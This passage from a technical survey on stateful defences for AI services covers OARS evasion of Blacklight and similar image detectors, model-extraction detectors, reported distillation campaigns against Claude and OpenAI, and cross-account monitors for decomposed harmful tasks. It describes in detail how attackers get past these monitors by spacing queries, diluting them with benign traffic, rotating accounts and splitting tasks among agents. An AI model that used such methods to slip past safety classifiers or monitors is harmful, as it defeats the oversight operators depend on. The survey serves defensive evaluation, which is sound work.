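| Square, using probabilities | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

Without OARS, every attack in the table had a success rate of 0%. That baseline is a little unfair, because Feng and colleagues stopped those attacks at the first refusal. But Blacklight's developers had already found that attackers who kept going after a refusal also failed, so most of the gain must come from learning how different the queries have to be. The exception is SurFree, which succeeded on 79% of CIFAR-10 images just by replacing refused queries, without this learning.

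The ImageNet results are more mixed. Three of the four attacks that use only labels succeeded on half the images or fewer, and two of them needed around 30,000 queries or more. So Blacklight still offered some protection for large images if the service returned only labels. But an attacker who could choose the method would pick SurFree, which succeeded 93% of the time with about 1,000 queries.

The other detectors did no better, and at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against every combination of detector and dataset. Stateful Detection bans accounts, so Feng and colleagues used one account and about 50 queries to find out how the service responds, then ran the ordinary attacks from a series of new accounts. These attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of images and used between 2 and 21 accounts on average. The best attack in Chen and colleagues' own tests needed about 97 accounts,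 and attacks have become much more efficient since then.

OARS also costs little. Blacklight adds about 640 queries to the roughly 900 that NES needs for a CIFAR-10 image without a detector. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries at the time, so the extra queries cost less than $1. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. These estimates assume that the service, like Blacklight, keeps refusing individual queries and never closes the account. They would be much too low for a service that acted on repeated refusals and charged for identity checks.

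### Changing the settings

An operator's first thought might be to adjust Blacklight. Feng and colleagues tried several changes on CIFAR-10:

| Change to Blacklight | Success of OARS attacks | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Flag images that share about 15 of 50 hashes instead of 25 | Over 63% for every attack | Rose from 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Use other window lengths and bin widths | 80% to 100% | Held at 0.2% |
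| Replace the fingerprints with PHash or PDQ, two standard image-matching methods | 99% and 96% for NES | Not reported |
| Run Blacklight and PIHA together | 63% to 95% | Higher than for either alone |

Loosening the threshold failed because OARS measured the new threshold and moved its queries further apart. The looser setting made false alarms more than four times as common, yet the attacker's queries were still close enough together to be useful. Combining two detectors failed for a similar reason. The attacker doesn't need to know which one refused a query, so the pair behaves like a single detector with a more complicated rule.

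OARS may also work on text. Blacklight reduced the success rate of a standard synonym-replacement attack from 100% to 0%. A preliminary text version of OARS raised it back up to 78%, but changed 20% of the words on average. A reader might well notice that, so this result is weaker than the ones for images.

Hiding the refusals wouldn't have been enough to protect Blacklight, because its design is public. Lee and colleagues (the team that studied soft labels) used that design to build an attack that evades Blacklight with far less probing than OARS. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also reports evading Blacklight, by adding randomness to an attack so that its queries no longer produce matching fingerprints.

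### Detectors that look for longer patterns

Because OARS works by making each query less similar to earlier ones, later detectors analyze many queries together. The evidence for the three detectors below comes from their own developers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, link each new query to the most similar earlier one, as long as the similarity exceeds a minimum. (They are a different team from Blacklight's developers.) Linked queries form groups, and the score of a group G is the sum of the similarities along its links:

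s(G) = Σ sim(link), over all links in G.

Scoring a group of queries by the sum of the similarities between linked queries works better than using the average. Suppose OARS reduces the similarity between linked queries to 0.2. A group of 100 such queries has 99 links and a score of 19.8, while two nearly identical holiday photographs with a similarity of 0.9 score only 0.9. Averaging would wrongly rank the photographs above the attack. A statistical test then picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a neural network examines how their queries are connected. An attack tends to produce a cluster of queries around one image, then another cluster a small step away, whereas harmless images link up haphazardly.

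OARS attacks succeeded 4% of the time on average against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The highest rates were 20% for Square and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10. These attacks finish within ten queries on some images, and the detector ignores groups of 15 or fewer. Its false-positive rate on video frames of faces, which are harmless near-duplicates, was 0.23%, compared with 32% for Blacklight and 24% for PIHA.

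These results are impressive, but the attacker in these tests wasn't trying to fool this detector. Li and colleagues used OARS with its default settings, and OARS searches for queries that don't match any individual earlier query. They argue that an attacker who took larger steps to keep queries from forming a group would usually fail, which is plausible. An attack designed to keep the group score low would be a better test.

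They are also too confident about patient attackers. The detector clears its memory every 24 hours, and they calculate that someone who stops before each alarm and resumes the next day would need 333 days on average to finish an attack. But the time varies widely. SurFree needs only 167 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, and the detector catches it after about 45, so the same calculation gives less than four days.

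*Mind the Gap* examines the change from each query to the next. If x_i is the latest query, the change is δ_i = x_i − x_(i−1), and the detector computes the cosine of the angle between δ_(i−1) and δ_i. Suppose an attacker adds independent random noise u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same image. The two changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In an image with thousands of colour values, random noise vectors are almost perpendicular and have nearly the same length L, so

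cos ≈ −L² / (√2·L · √2·L) = −0.5.

Because the length L cancels out, an attacker who adds more noise to make the queries less alike, as OARS does, gets the same cosine as before. Different attacks produce different typical cosines, while harmless images produce widely scattered ones. The detector makes a histogram of the last 256 cosines and uses a neural network to check whether it looks like an attack.

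Three OARS attacks never succeeded against this detector, and OARS with Square succeeded 5% of the time. Against Blacklight, the same four attacks succeeded 75% to 98% of the time. The published comparison leaves out OARS with SurFree, which would have been a useful test because it typically needs only 145 queries against Blacklight, fewer than the histogram covers. The detector also wrongly flagged 18% of successive film frames, only somewhat better than Blacklight's 25%.

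Its main weakness is that it depends on the order of the queries, so an attacker who knows this can send harmless images between attack queries. The detection rate stayed at 100% with up to 1.5 harmless images per attack query, fell to about 80% with two, and was close to zero with ten. For one attack, adding 2.5 harmless images per attack query raised the total from about 2,200 queries to 7,100, which would cost only an extra $5 to $7 at the prices above.

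To fix this, the developers added a screener that discards any query that resembles none of the previous 100. It restored detection to over 99%, even with ten harmless images per attack query. But in a busy service, other customers' queries would put far more than ten harmless images between attack queries. If one query in 1,000 belongs to an attack, the previous 100 usually contain no other attack query, so the screener would discard the attack queries too. The operator could use a longer memory or watch each account separately, but an attacker could evade separate monitoring by opening a new account. The screener also relies on similarity between images, which OARS reduces, and its main tests didn't combine OARS with harmless images.

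Lee and colleagues' detector from June 2026 has two stages. The first looks for similar queries, with a looser threshold than Blacklight's and more randomness. The second takes each run of at least 15 similar queries and uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether the probabilities the model returned are correlated over time. In a mixed stream of ImageNet pictures and camera footage, the detector had an average false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight. Even 6% is too high for a service that refuses every flagged query.

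Lee and colleagues tried two OARS attacks, and neither succeeded on any of 20 images from CIFAR-10 or 20 from ImageNet. With so few images, the true success rate on either dataset could still be as high as 14%. A more serious reason for doubt is that Blacklight stopped both attacks on every CIFAR-10 image in the same test, whereas Feng and colleagues had success rates of 82% and 98% with them. This suggests that Lee and colleagues ran a weaker version of OARS.

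They also tested only the first stage. The full detector raises an alarm only when both stages do, so it can't be harder to evade than the first stage alone. An attacker who can't avoid sending similar queries might instead hide the correlation in the probabilities, but they didn't test this.

### Looking at flags in batches

Visible verdicts cause the same problem for language models. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that attackers can learn to get past safety classifiers even when they see only whether each attempt was flagged. Most services can't avoid revealing that much, because customers notice when they don't get an answer. Someone who splits a harmful task into smaller requests can also learn from which ones are blocked.

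The attacker keeps the one attempt that passes, and a detector that checks each query alone can't catch it. But the failed attempts are in the log, so an operator can collect the flags over an hour or a day and look for signs that someone is searching for a way past the detector.

The simplest sign of an attacker is the number of flags on an account. Suppose an honest customer sends 1,000 queries a month and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them at random. The customer then averages one flag a month, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. An attacker who needs hundreds of failed attempts would stand out. A security firm whose ordinary work resembles an attack would too, so someone has to read a sample of the queries before closing the account. Repeated small variations on one forbidden request look different from a day's varied security work.

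An attacker can spread the search over many accounts so that each gets only one or two flags. The operator should therefore also compare flagged queries across accounts, which is practical because few queries are flagged. In the service with 10 million queries a day and 10,099 flags, comparing every pair of flagged queries takes about 51 million comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of queries would take 50 trillion.

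Closing accounts in batches reveals less about the rule than responding to each alarm immediately. If the operator closes 40 linked accounts at the end of the day, the attacker can't easily tell which of several thousand queries triggered the alarm. The operator can hide more by using two thresholds, a high one for refusing queries and a lower one for silently recording them. Someone who learns to stay just below the high threshold will then build up a long record of flagged queries.

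The image detectors provide some evidence that searches leave such traces. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an OARS attack got past Blacklight after 3,075 queries, and Blacklight flagged about 80 of them (2.6%). At a false-positive rate of 0.37%, an honest customer who sent as many queries would get about 11 flags. Blacklight judged each query separately, so the 80 flags didn't stop the attack, but an operator who counted them could have seen that something was wrong.

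Like other offline checks, batches come too late to stop a short attack. They also do little against someone who already knows the rule. In *Mind the Gap*'s tests, OARS with NES succeeded against Blacklight 97.5% of the time at the largest noise setting, with a detection rate of 0.0%. An attacker who has learned the right setting elsewhere, perhaps from a published paper or a private copy of the detector, can start with it and raise almost no flags.

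## Detecting attempts to copy the model

In model extraction, the attacker trains a copy on the model's answers. The attacker wants the copy to behave like the original on every kind of input that matters, so the queries should be varied. The queries can also look harmless, since a company copying a coding assistant mostly asks for ordinary code. Detectors that look for similar queries or forbidden requests may therefore miss the attack. The defender is left with the overall distribution of a client's queries and evidence of who is sending them.

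### PRADA and distances that are too regular

The first extraction attacks on image classifiers left an obvious trace because the attackers had few real images and had to make the rest. In one attack, they changed every pixel of a real image by a fixed amount, using their current copy of the model to choose whether to raise or lower each one. For a 28 × 28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by 0.1 produces a new image at a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original, or slightly less if some pixels are already fully black or white. Thousands of such images produce a spike near 2.8 in the distribution of these distances.

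Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built a detector that looks for such irregularities. They expected the distances between an honest client's images to be roughly normally distributed, as distances between random points in a bounded space are. PRADA handles each client separately:

1. It finds the label the model gave the new query and measures the distance to the nearest stored query with the same label. It adds this distance to a list D.
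2. It stores the query only if that distance exceeds the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for that label's stored queries. This keeps the store small by leaving out near-copies.
3. Once D contains more than 100 distances, it discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W for the rest.
4. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ.

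The statistic is

W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²,

where x_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the constants a_i come from the values expected in a sorted normal sample. W is close to 1 for normal data, and a spike lowers it.

The table shows how many queries three attacks could send before PRADA raised an alarm. The first starts from random points and searches for boundaries between labels. The other two start from real images and alter them in small or large steps.

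| Classifier | δ | False-positive rate | Random points | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 |

PRADA usually caught an attack soon after it switched to manufactured images. Juuti and colleagues report that PRADA detected all earlier extraction attacks without false positives, which is true of the first two attacks in the table. The third attack was their own. PRADA missed it on traffic signs at the two lower thresholds because the attack's large steps happened to produce distances that looked normal.

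The 0.1% in the last row excludes a test in which Juuti and colleagues simulated a car photographing the same road sign 30 times as it approached. At δ = 0.94 this harmless traffic set off many alarms, and the researchers concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

The false-positive rates in the table are the share of 50-query blocks with at least one alarm. At a rate of 0.6%, a client who sends 6,000 queries, or 120 blocks, would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm if the blocks were independent. But D carries over from one block to the next, so the alarms probably fall on fewer clients. The zero for digits comes from only 15 simulated clients, so it is compatible with a detector that flags up to 18% of honest clients.

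An attacker who knows the rule can add dummy queries whose distances fill in the gaps around the spike. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. The small-step attack on digits would need 14,274 extra queries, which would cost $14 to $21 at $1 to $1.50 per thousand. That is a lower bound, because they calculated the distances the attacker would need but did not make images that produce them. Several simple ways of making such images failed.

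### Copying with ordinary pictures

Later attackers no longer needed to make their own images. KnockoffNets, for example, sends real pictures unrelated to the model's task, so its queries lack the fixed step that PRADA detects. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated this attack by sending pictures of clothes to a classifier of digits, and small photographs from one collection to a classifier trained on another. It found PRADA unsuitable against KnockoffNets and two other recent methods, DFME and DFMS. The paper promotes a rival defence, but other researchers had already reached the same conclusion about attacks that use unrelated pictures.

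*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduces VarDetect, which measures how closely a client's images resemble the model's training data instead of how far apart the client's images are from each other. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and tries to reconstruct the image from those numbers. The researchers train the autoencoder to place the model's training images near one point and noisy versions of them near another. They don't need examples of attacks, and they expect unfamiliar images to land nearer the noisy ones.

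VarDetect keeps each user's last 100 queries and compares them with the training images using the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(A, B) = ‖ mean of φ(a) over A − mean of φ(b) over B ‖.

Here A contains the compressed training images, B contains the user's compressed queries, and φ maps each image into a space where differences between the distributions appear as differences between the means. The detector raises an alarm when the MMD exceeds a threshold. Because it tests queries in groups of 100, one strange image from an honest user has little effect on the MMD.

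Pal and colleagues tested three kinds of attacker and two kinds of honest user. One kind of honest user sent images from related classes that the model hadn't been trained on, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect caught every attacker and flagged neither honest user on all three classifiers. They write that higher thresholds also work, but at 1.0 it missed the attacker who sent unrelated photographs on two of the three classifiers. At 0.25 it flagged the honest user who sent unfamiliar classes, again on two of the three. The usable range is therefore narrow. The results show only whether each kind of user set off an alarm, so they don't give a false-positive rate.

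The next table shows how accurate the attacker's copy was without VarDetect and when VarDetect blocked the attacker at the first alarm. The attacker could make up to 100,000 queries.

| Classifier | Random images | Altered real images | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 25% → 8% | 85% → 76% | 81% → 12% |
| Traffic signs | 69% → 5% | 90% → 54% | 94% → 7% |
| House numbers | 51% → 15% | 71% → 41% | 93% → 16% |

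VarDetect made the copies based on unrelated photographs almost useless. It was much less effective against attackers who started with some real images of the right kind, probably because even a few such labelled examples are enough to train a decent classifier.

Pal and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. One tried to alter images so that the autoencoder would place them near the training data, and failed at every setting. Another hid attack queries among harmless ones. On the clothes classifier, VarDetect caught this attacker when 15% of the queries were attack queries but not when 5% were. At 5%, an attacker who needs 100,000 useful answers has to send 2 million queries.

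Opening more accounts would be much cheaper. VarDetect makes no comparison until it has collected 100 queries from a user, so an attacker with 1,000 accounts could send 100 queries from each and collect all 100,000 answers without being checked. PRADA has a similar weakness because it also needs 100 distances before it starts checking. Neither team tested an attacker with many accounts.

### A limit on detectors that read only queries

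Elementary probability limits how well any such detector can work. Let P be the distribution of an honest customer's queries and Q the distribution of an attacker's. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Raising an alarm is such an event, so if the detector reads n independent queries from an account, its detection rate D and false-positive rate F by account satisfy

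D − F ≤ TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≤ n · TV(P, Q),

where Pⁿ and Qⁿ are the distributions of all n queries together. Suppose TV(P, Q) is 0.0001. A detector that reads 670 queries from an account can then have a detection rate at most 6.7 percentage points above its false-positive rate, however clever its design. If it could combine 10,000 queries, the bound would allow perfect detection, though it wouldn't guarantee it. This is a strong reason to link accounts before judging them.

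If the attacker's queries have the same distribution as an honest customer's, the right-hand side is zero, and the detector flags the attacker and the customer equally often. Such an attacker can still copy a classifier, because ordinary inputs with correct labels are enough to train one. The only drawback for the attacker is that copying may take more queries, since specially chosen ones can reveal more per answer.

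An operator could alter the answers instead of trying to recognise the attacker, but this has limits too. *D-ADD* points out that if the service distorts the probabilities but leaves the most likely label correct, the attacker can keep the label and ignore the rest. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, for classifiers with two labels, an attacker can overcome a defence that sometimes returns a wrong label with only a logarithmic factor more queries. For example, copying a model that separates the labels with a flat boundary in d dimensions takes about d · log(1/ε) queries for an error of ε, so each halving of the error adds the same number of queries. These proofs don't cover language models, which are far more complicated.

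### Three campaigns against Claude

The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described in February 2026 generated 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each. If an account were active for a month, that would be about 22 exchanges a day, which is normal for a programmer. A volume limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop many paying customers.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely around this average. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and the remaining accounts averaged fewer than 600. A volume limit might have caught some of Moonshot's accounts but would have missed much of the other activity.

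Anthropic instead describes patterns across accounts. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning. Any analyst might write that, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful training data. Anthropic has built a classifier to detect such requests.

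Anthropic says it used different evidence to identify who was behind the accounts: IP addresses, request metadata (information sent with a request besides its text), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

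Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. The evidence it describes would be persuasive if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic hasn't published the metadata. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the interactions only as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". Toner also says that OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and that all three companies consider it a breach of their terms of service.

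### Small accounts and borrowed customers

Later reports describe even less traffic per account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt that July to extract the intermediate reasoning steps that OpenAI hides from customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users on two days. The same article says that Anthropic, in a September report, accused Moonshot of sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days.

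| Activity, as the accuser describes it | Requests | Accounts or users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three campaigns against Claude | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Moonshot's traffic to Claude over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Reasoning extraction at OpenAI over two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

An account that sends only four requests would not exceed any sensible volume limit, but the requests shared an extraction pattern, which gave OpenAI a better clue. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that a search for related prompts led to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, nearly four times the original number. OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether one actor was behind all of it.

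Moonshot's alleged traffic to Claude is harder to detect from its text because the requests reportedly came from Moonshot's own customers. If so, their content was ordinary, and Q may have been very close to P. The operator would have to rely mainly on metadata.

Linking accounts can make weak evidence much stronger. Suppose honest accounts ask for step-by-step reasoning in 30% of their requests on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between accounts. An account at 45% is unremarkable, because about one honest account in six is at least that high. But the average of 100 unrelated honest accounts has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. If 100 accounts that share a payment card average 45%, they are ten standard deviations above the mean, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

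Linked accounts may be honest. Students in a university course, for example, may share a network, a payment method and the same homework. An operator should therefore calibrate the detector on groups of honest accounts that belong together, such as companies, classes and customers of a reseller, and count false alarms by group as well as by account.

Attackers also try to make their requests harder to link. Anthropic describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace them as they are banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. This resembles the attacker who diluted queries to evade VarDetect, except that here the customers supply the harmless queries and probably pay for them. Banning the accounts may therefore cut off customers who know nothing about the copying, although they are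 using a service that Anthropic doesn't permit.

### The joint advisory

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It recommends that targeted companies monitor for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. It also urges model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, because one campaign may use them all.

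Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including sudden changes in identifying metadata and use around the clock without idle periods. Constant use makes sense as a sign on a subscription meant for one person, but it would be a poor test for business customers, whose software often runs all night.

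The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected attackers. Help Net Security mentions limiting the depth of reasoning and moving suspects to a less capable model without telling them. An honest customer flagged by mistake may never find out why the answers got worse. These changes may not fool a careful attacker for long, since the agencies say the campaigns use quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

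The advisory gives more detail about the accused companies than about the evidence. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The date may only be careless, since DeepSeek kept updating its models, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat every item on the list as established.

### Protecting the model's reasoning

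OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, covers both how to detect copying and how to make a model harder to copy. An operator should evaluate the two separately. Some details in the table come from ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report on the announcement.

| OpenAI's measure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Classifiers that check inputs and outputs for reasoning extraction | Detection within a request |
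| Investigations of account networks | Detection across accounts |
| Sharing signs of attacks with other providers | Detection across companies |
| Training the model to refuse requests for its reasoning | Protection |
| Discarding stored reasoning if someone changes the earlier conversation | Protection |
| Preventing older models from reading newer models' reasoning | Protection |

The last two measures respond to a weakness in how the service stored reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the software returns with the next request. Without breaking the encryption, the attackers took the encrypted reasoning to a different conversation and tried to get a model to write it out.

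In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These improvements are large, even though the attacks adapted to the defences. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and they measure how often attacks extract hidden reasoning, not how often OpenAI detects a campaign.

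A competitor can also train on the model's answers, which the new safeguards leave visible. OpenAI compared a copy trained on the exact reasoning with one trained on what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy trained on exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tasks after initial training. After further training, it was ahead only when both copies could use the most computation tested. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to make copying less effective without preventing it.

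### Disputed accusations and missing error rates

The accused companies have said little in public about these specific claims. Moonshot denied in July 2026 that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Two months later, the agencies claimed that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the advisory as an attack on China's AI industry. The article also says that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment.

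People also disagree about what should count as an attack. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by someone who helped build the open Olmo models, describes distillation from commercial models as standard industry practice and a long-standing grey area. The Olmo models learned partly from the answers of closed models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the accusers have also faced lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether a given account is breaking the rules.

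Detectors are difficult to test because copying a model can look like legitimate use. A researcher who collects 50,000 answers to study a model's mistakes may send the same queries as someone who collects them to train a competing model. The operator therefore can't always label past accounts correctly, and without correct labels it can't measure well how often a detector flags legitimate users or misses copying.

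In its February report, Anthropic didn't say what its detectors' false-positive rate was, how many accounts it closed by mistake, how long the campaigns lasted before it noticed them, or what share of known distillation traffic its detectors catch. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users in the July campaign had links to Moonshot, or how often the extraction worked.

Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation. We can't tell from this figure how many of those actions are correct. Suppose a service has 100 million honest accounts and closes 10,000 accounts a week. If it wrongly closes 1 in 100,000 honest accounts each week, 1,000 of those closures are mistakes. If it wrongly closes 1 in 20,000, 5,000 are mistakes, or half of the total.

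## Detecting a harmful task split over many requests

In a decomposition attack, an attacker might split a harmful task into three requests, A, B and C, and combine the answers on a private machine. Honest customers also make these requests every day. Copying a model takes thousands of answers, but this attacker may need only three, so the log contains much less evidence.

A stateless detector can't stop the attack without also refusing honest customers, because an attacker and a customer can send exactly the same request x:

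Pr(refuse x | an attacker sent it) = Pr(refuse x | a customer sent it).

If the detector refuses 1% of requests for each piece at random, it stops about 3% of attacks. To stop them all, it must choose at least one piece and refuse everyone who asks for it.

### How much splitting a task helps

In 2025, Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a procedure for generating questions that test decomposition attacks. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from a public test of hazardous knowledge to make them more harmful. The researchers kept a question only if several strong models that didn't refuse it gave the same answer, a model with strong safety training refused it, and weak open models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the generated biology questions passed, leaving 50. A smaller set covers cybersecurity.

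In the attack, a weak open model splits the question, sends the pieces to a strong model and works out the final answer from the replies. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
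| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question. Guessing among four choices would get about 25% right, so the real gain on GPT-5 is smaller than the table shows. When the strong model answered directly, splitting the question made the results worse, so the benefit comes from avoiding refusals rather than from solving problems better.

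The benefit also depends on the attacker's own model. When that was Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, the score was 73% with or without help from GPT-5. With Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-5's help raised the score from 68% to 78%.

### Following one account

The pieces in this benchmark differed slightly from innocent requests, so a classifier of single prompts could detect them to some extent. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard, an open classifier, could distinguish pieces of the refused questions from pieces of similar questions that models answer freely. Its AUC was 0.60 on this task, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

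If all the pieces come from one account, a stateful detector can evaluate them together. The simplest version checks only the account's most recent queries, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of view by sending harmless ones. The researchers therefore kept a buffer of the 30 most suspicious prompts from the account's whole history and had a language model judge them. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for accounts. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

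The buffer worked better than the recent-query window when attackers diluted their requests, but dilution still raised the false-positive rate significantly. The buffer starts empty for each new account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that changing accounts is a burden for attackers and may itself leave signs.

### Following one conversation

Other monitors follow a single conversation. One by Yueh-Han and colleagues tracks how a user's requests develop during a session, and TurnGate looks for the earliest answer that would complete a harmful capability. Sun and colleagues note that such monitors get their good results when they can read the whole history from which the attacker combines answers.

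In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which a weaker open model directs several GPT-5.2 agents. Each agent gets a narrow task that looks like ordinary engineering, and none knows the full objective. On a set of hard cybersecurity exercises, the weaker model solved none alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help.

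A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught essentially every decomposition attack within a single conversation but only about 20% of those spread over separate conversations. The spread-out attacks also took more than twice as many actions before the monitor caught them, and by then they could have carried out nearly the whole exploit.

### Clustering requests from different accounts

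The same team's defence looks for related requests across all accounts while the service is running. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request, with its conversation so far, a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model represents the text's meaning as numbers, as in Clio. The monitor adds the request to the nearest cluster of earlier ones, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
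3. The monitor checks whether the request is suspicious by itself, or whether the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold.
4. If either is true, a language model reads the request beside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster and decides whether to refuse it.

The monitor sums the highest scores, so several mildly suspicious requests can together trigger a review, as they can with CUSUM for one account. It compares each request with cluster centres rather than every stored conversation, and few requests reach the last step, so it adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

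The researchers hid attacks in ordinary coding and web traffic. The detection rate in the table is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks detected | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
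| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Clustering helps, but these false-positive rates are too high for a large service. With 10 million benign conversations a day, a rate of 1.47% would interrupt 147,000 of them. Real attack traffic is also likely to be far rarer than one conversation in 100, and the researchers report that the advantage of clustering narrows as benign traffic grows. Counting an attack as detected after one refusal is also generous, since the attacker may ask again.

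Six people with full access to the monitor attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that changing file names and vocabulary could spread related requests across several clusters, so the developers made the monitor search a set of nearby clusters instead of one. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts.

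### A detector that ignores accounts

The TwinGate detector (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a service that has no reliable information about who sent a request, so the detector has to find related pieces of a task in a single stream of everyone's requests. Bowen Sun is the first author of both this paper and the one on unlinkable identities.

Ordinary embeddings are poor at linking the parts of a split task, because two steps towards the same goal can be about quite different things. TwinGate therefore trains an encoder to give similar representations to parts of the same harmful task. This encoder may also group honest users interested in related topics, so a second encoder without this training checks these matches. Both are small enough to run while the main model is still processing the prompt.

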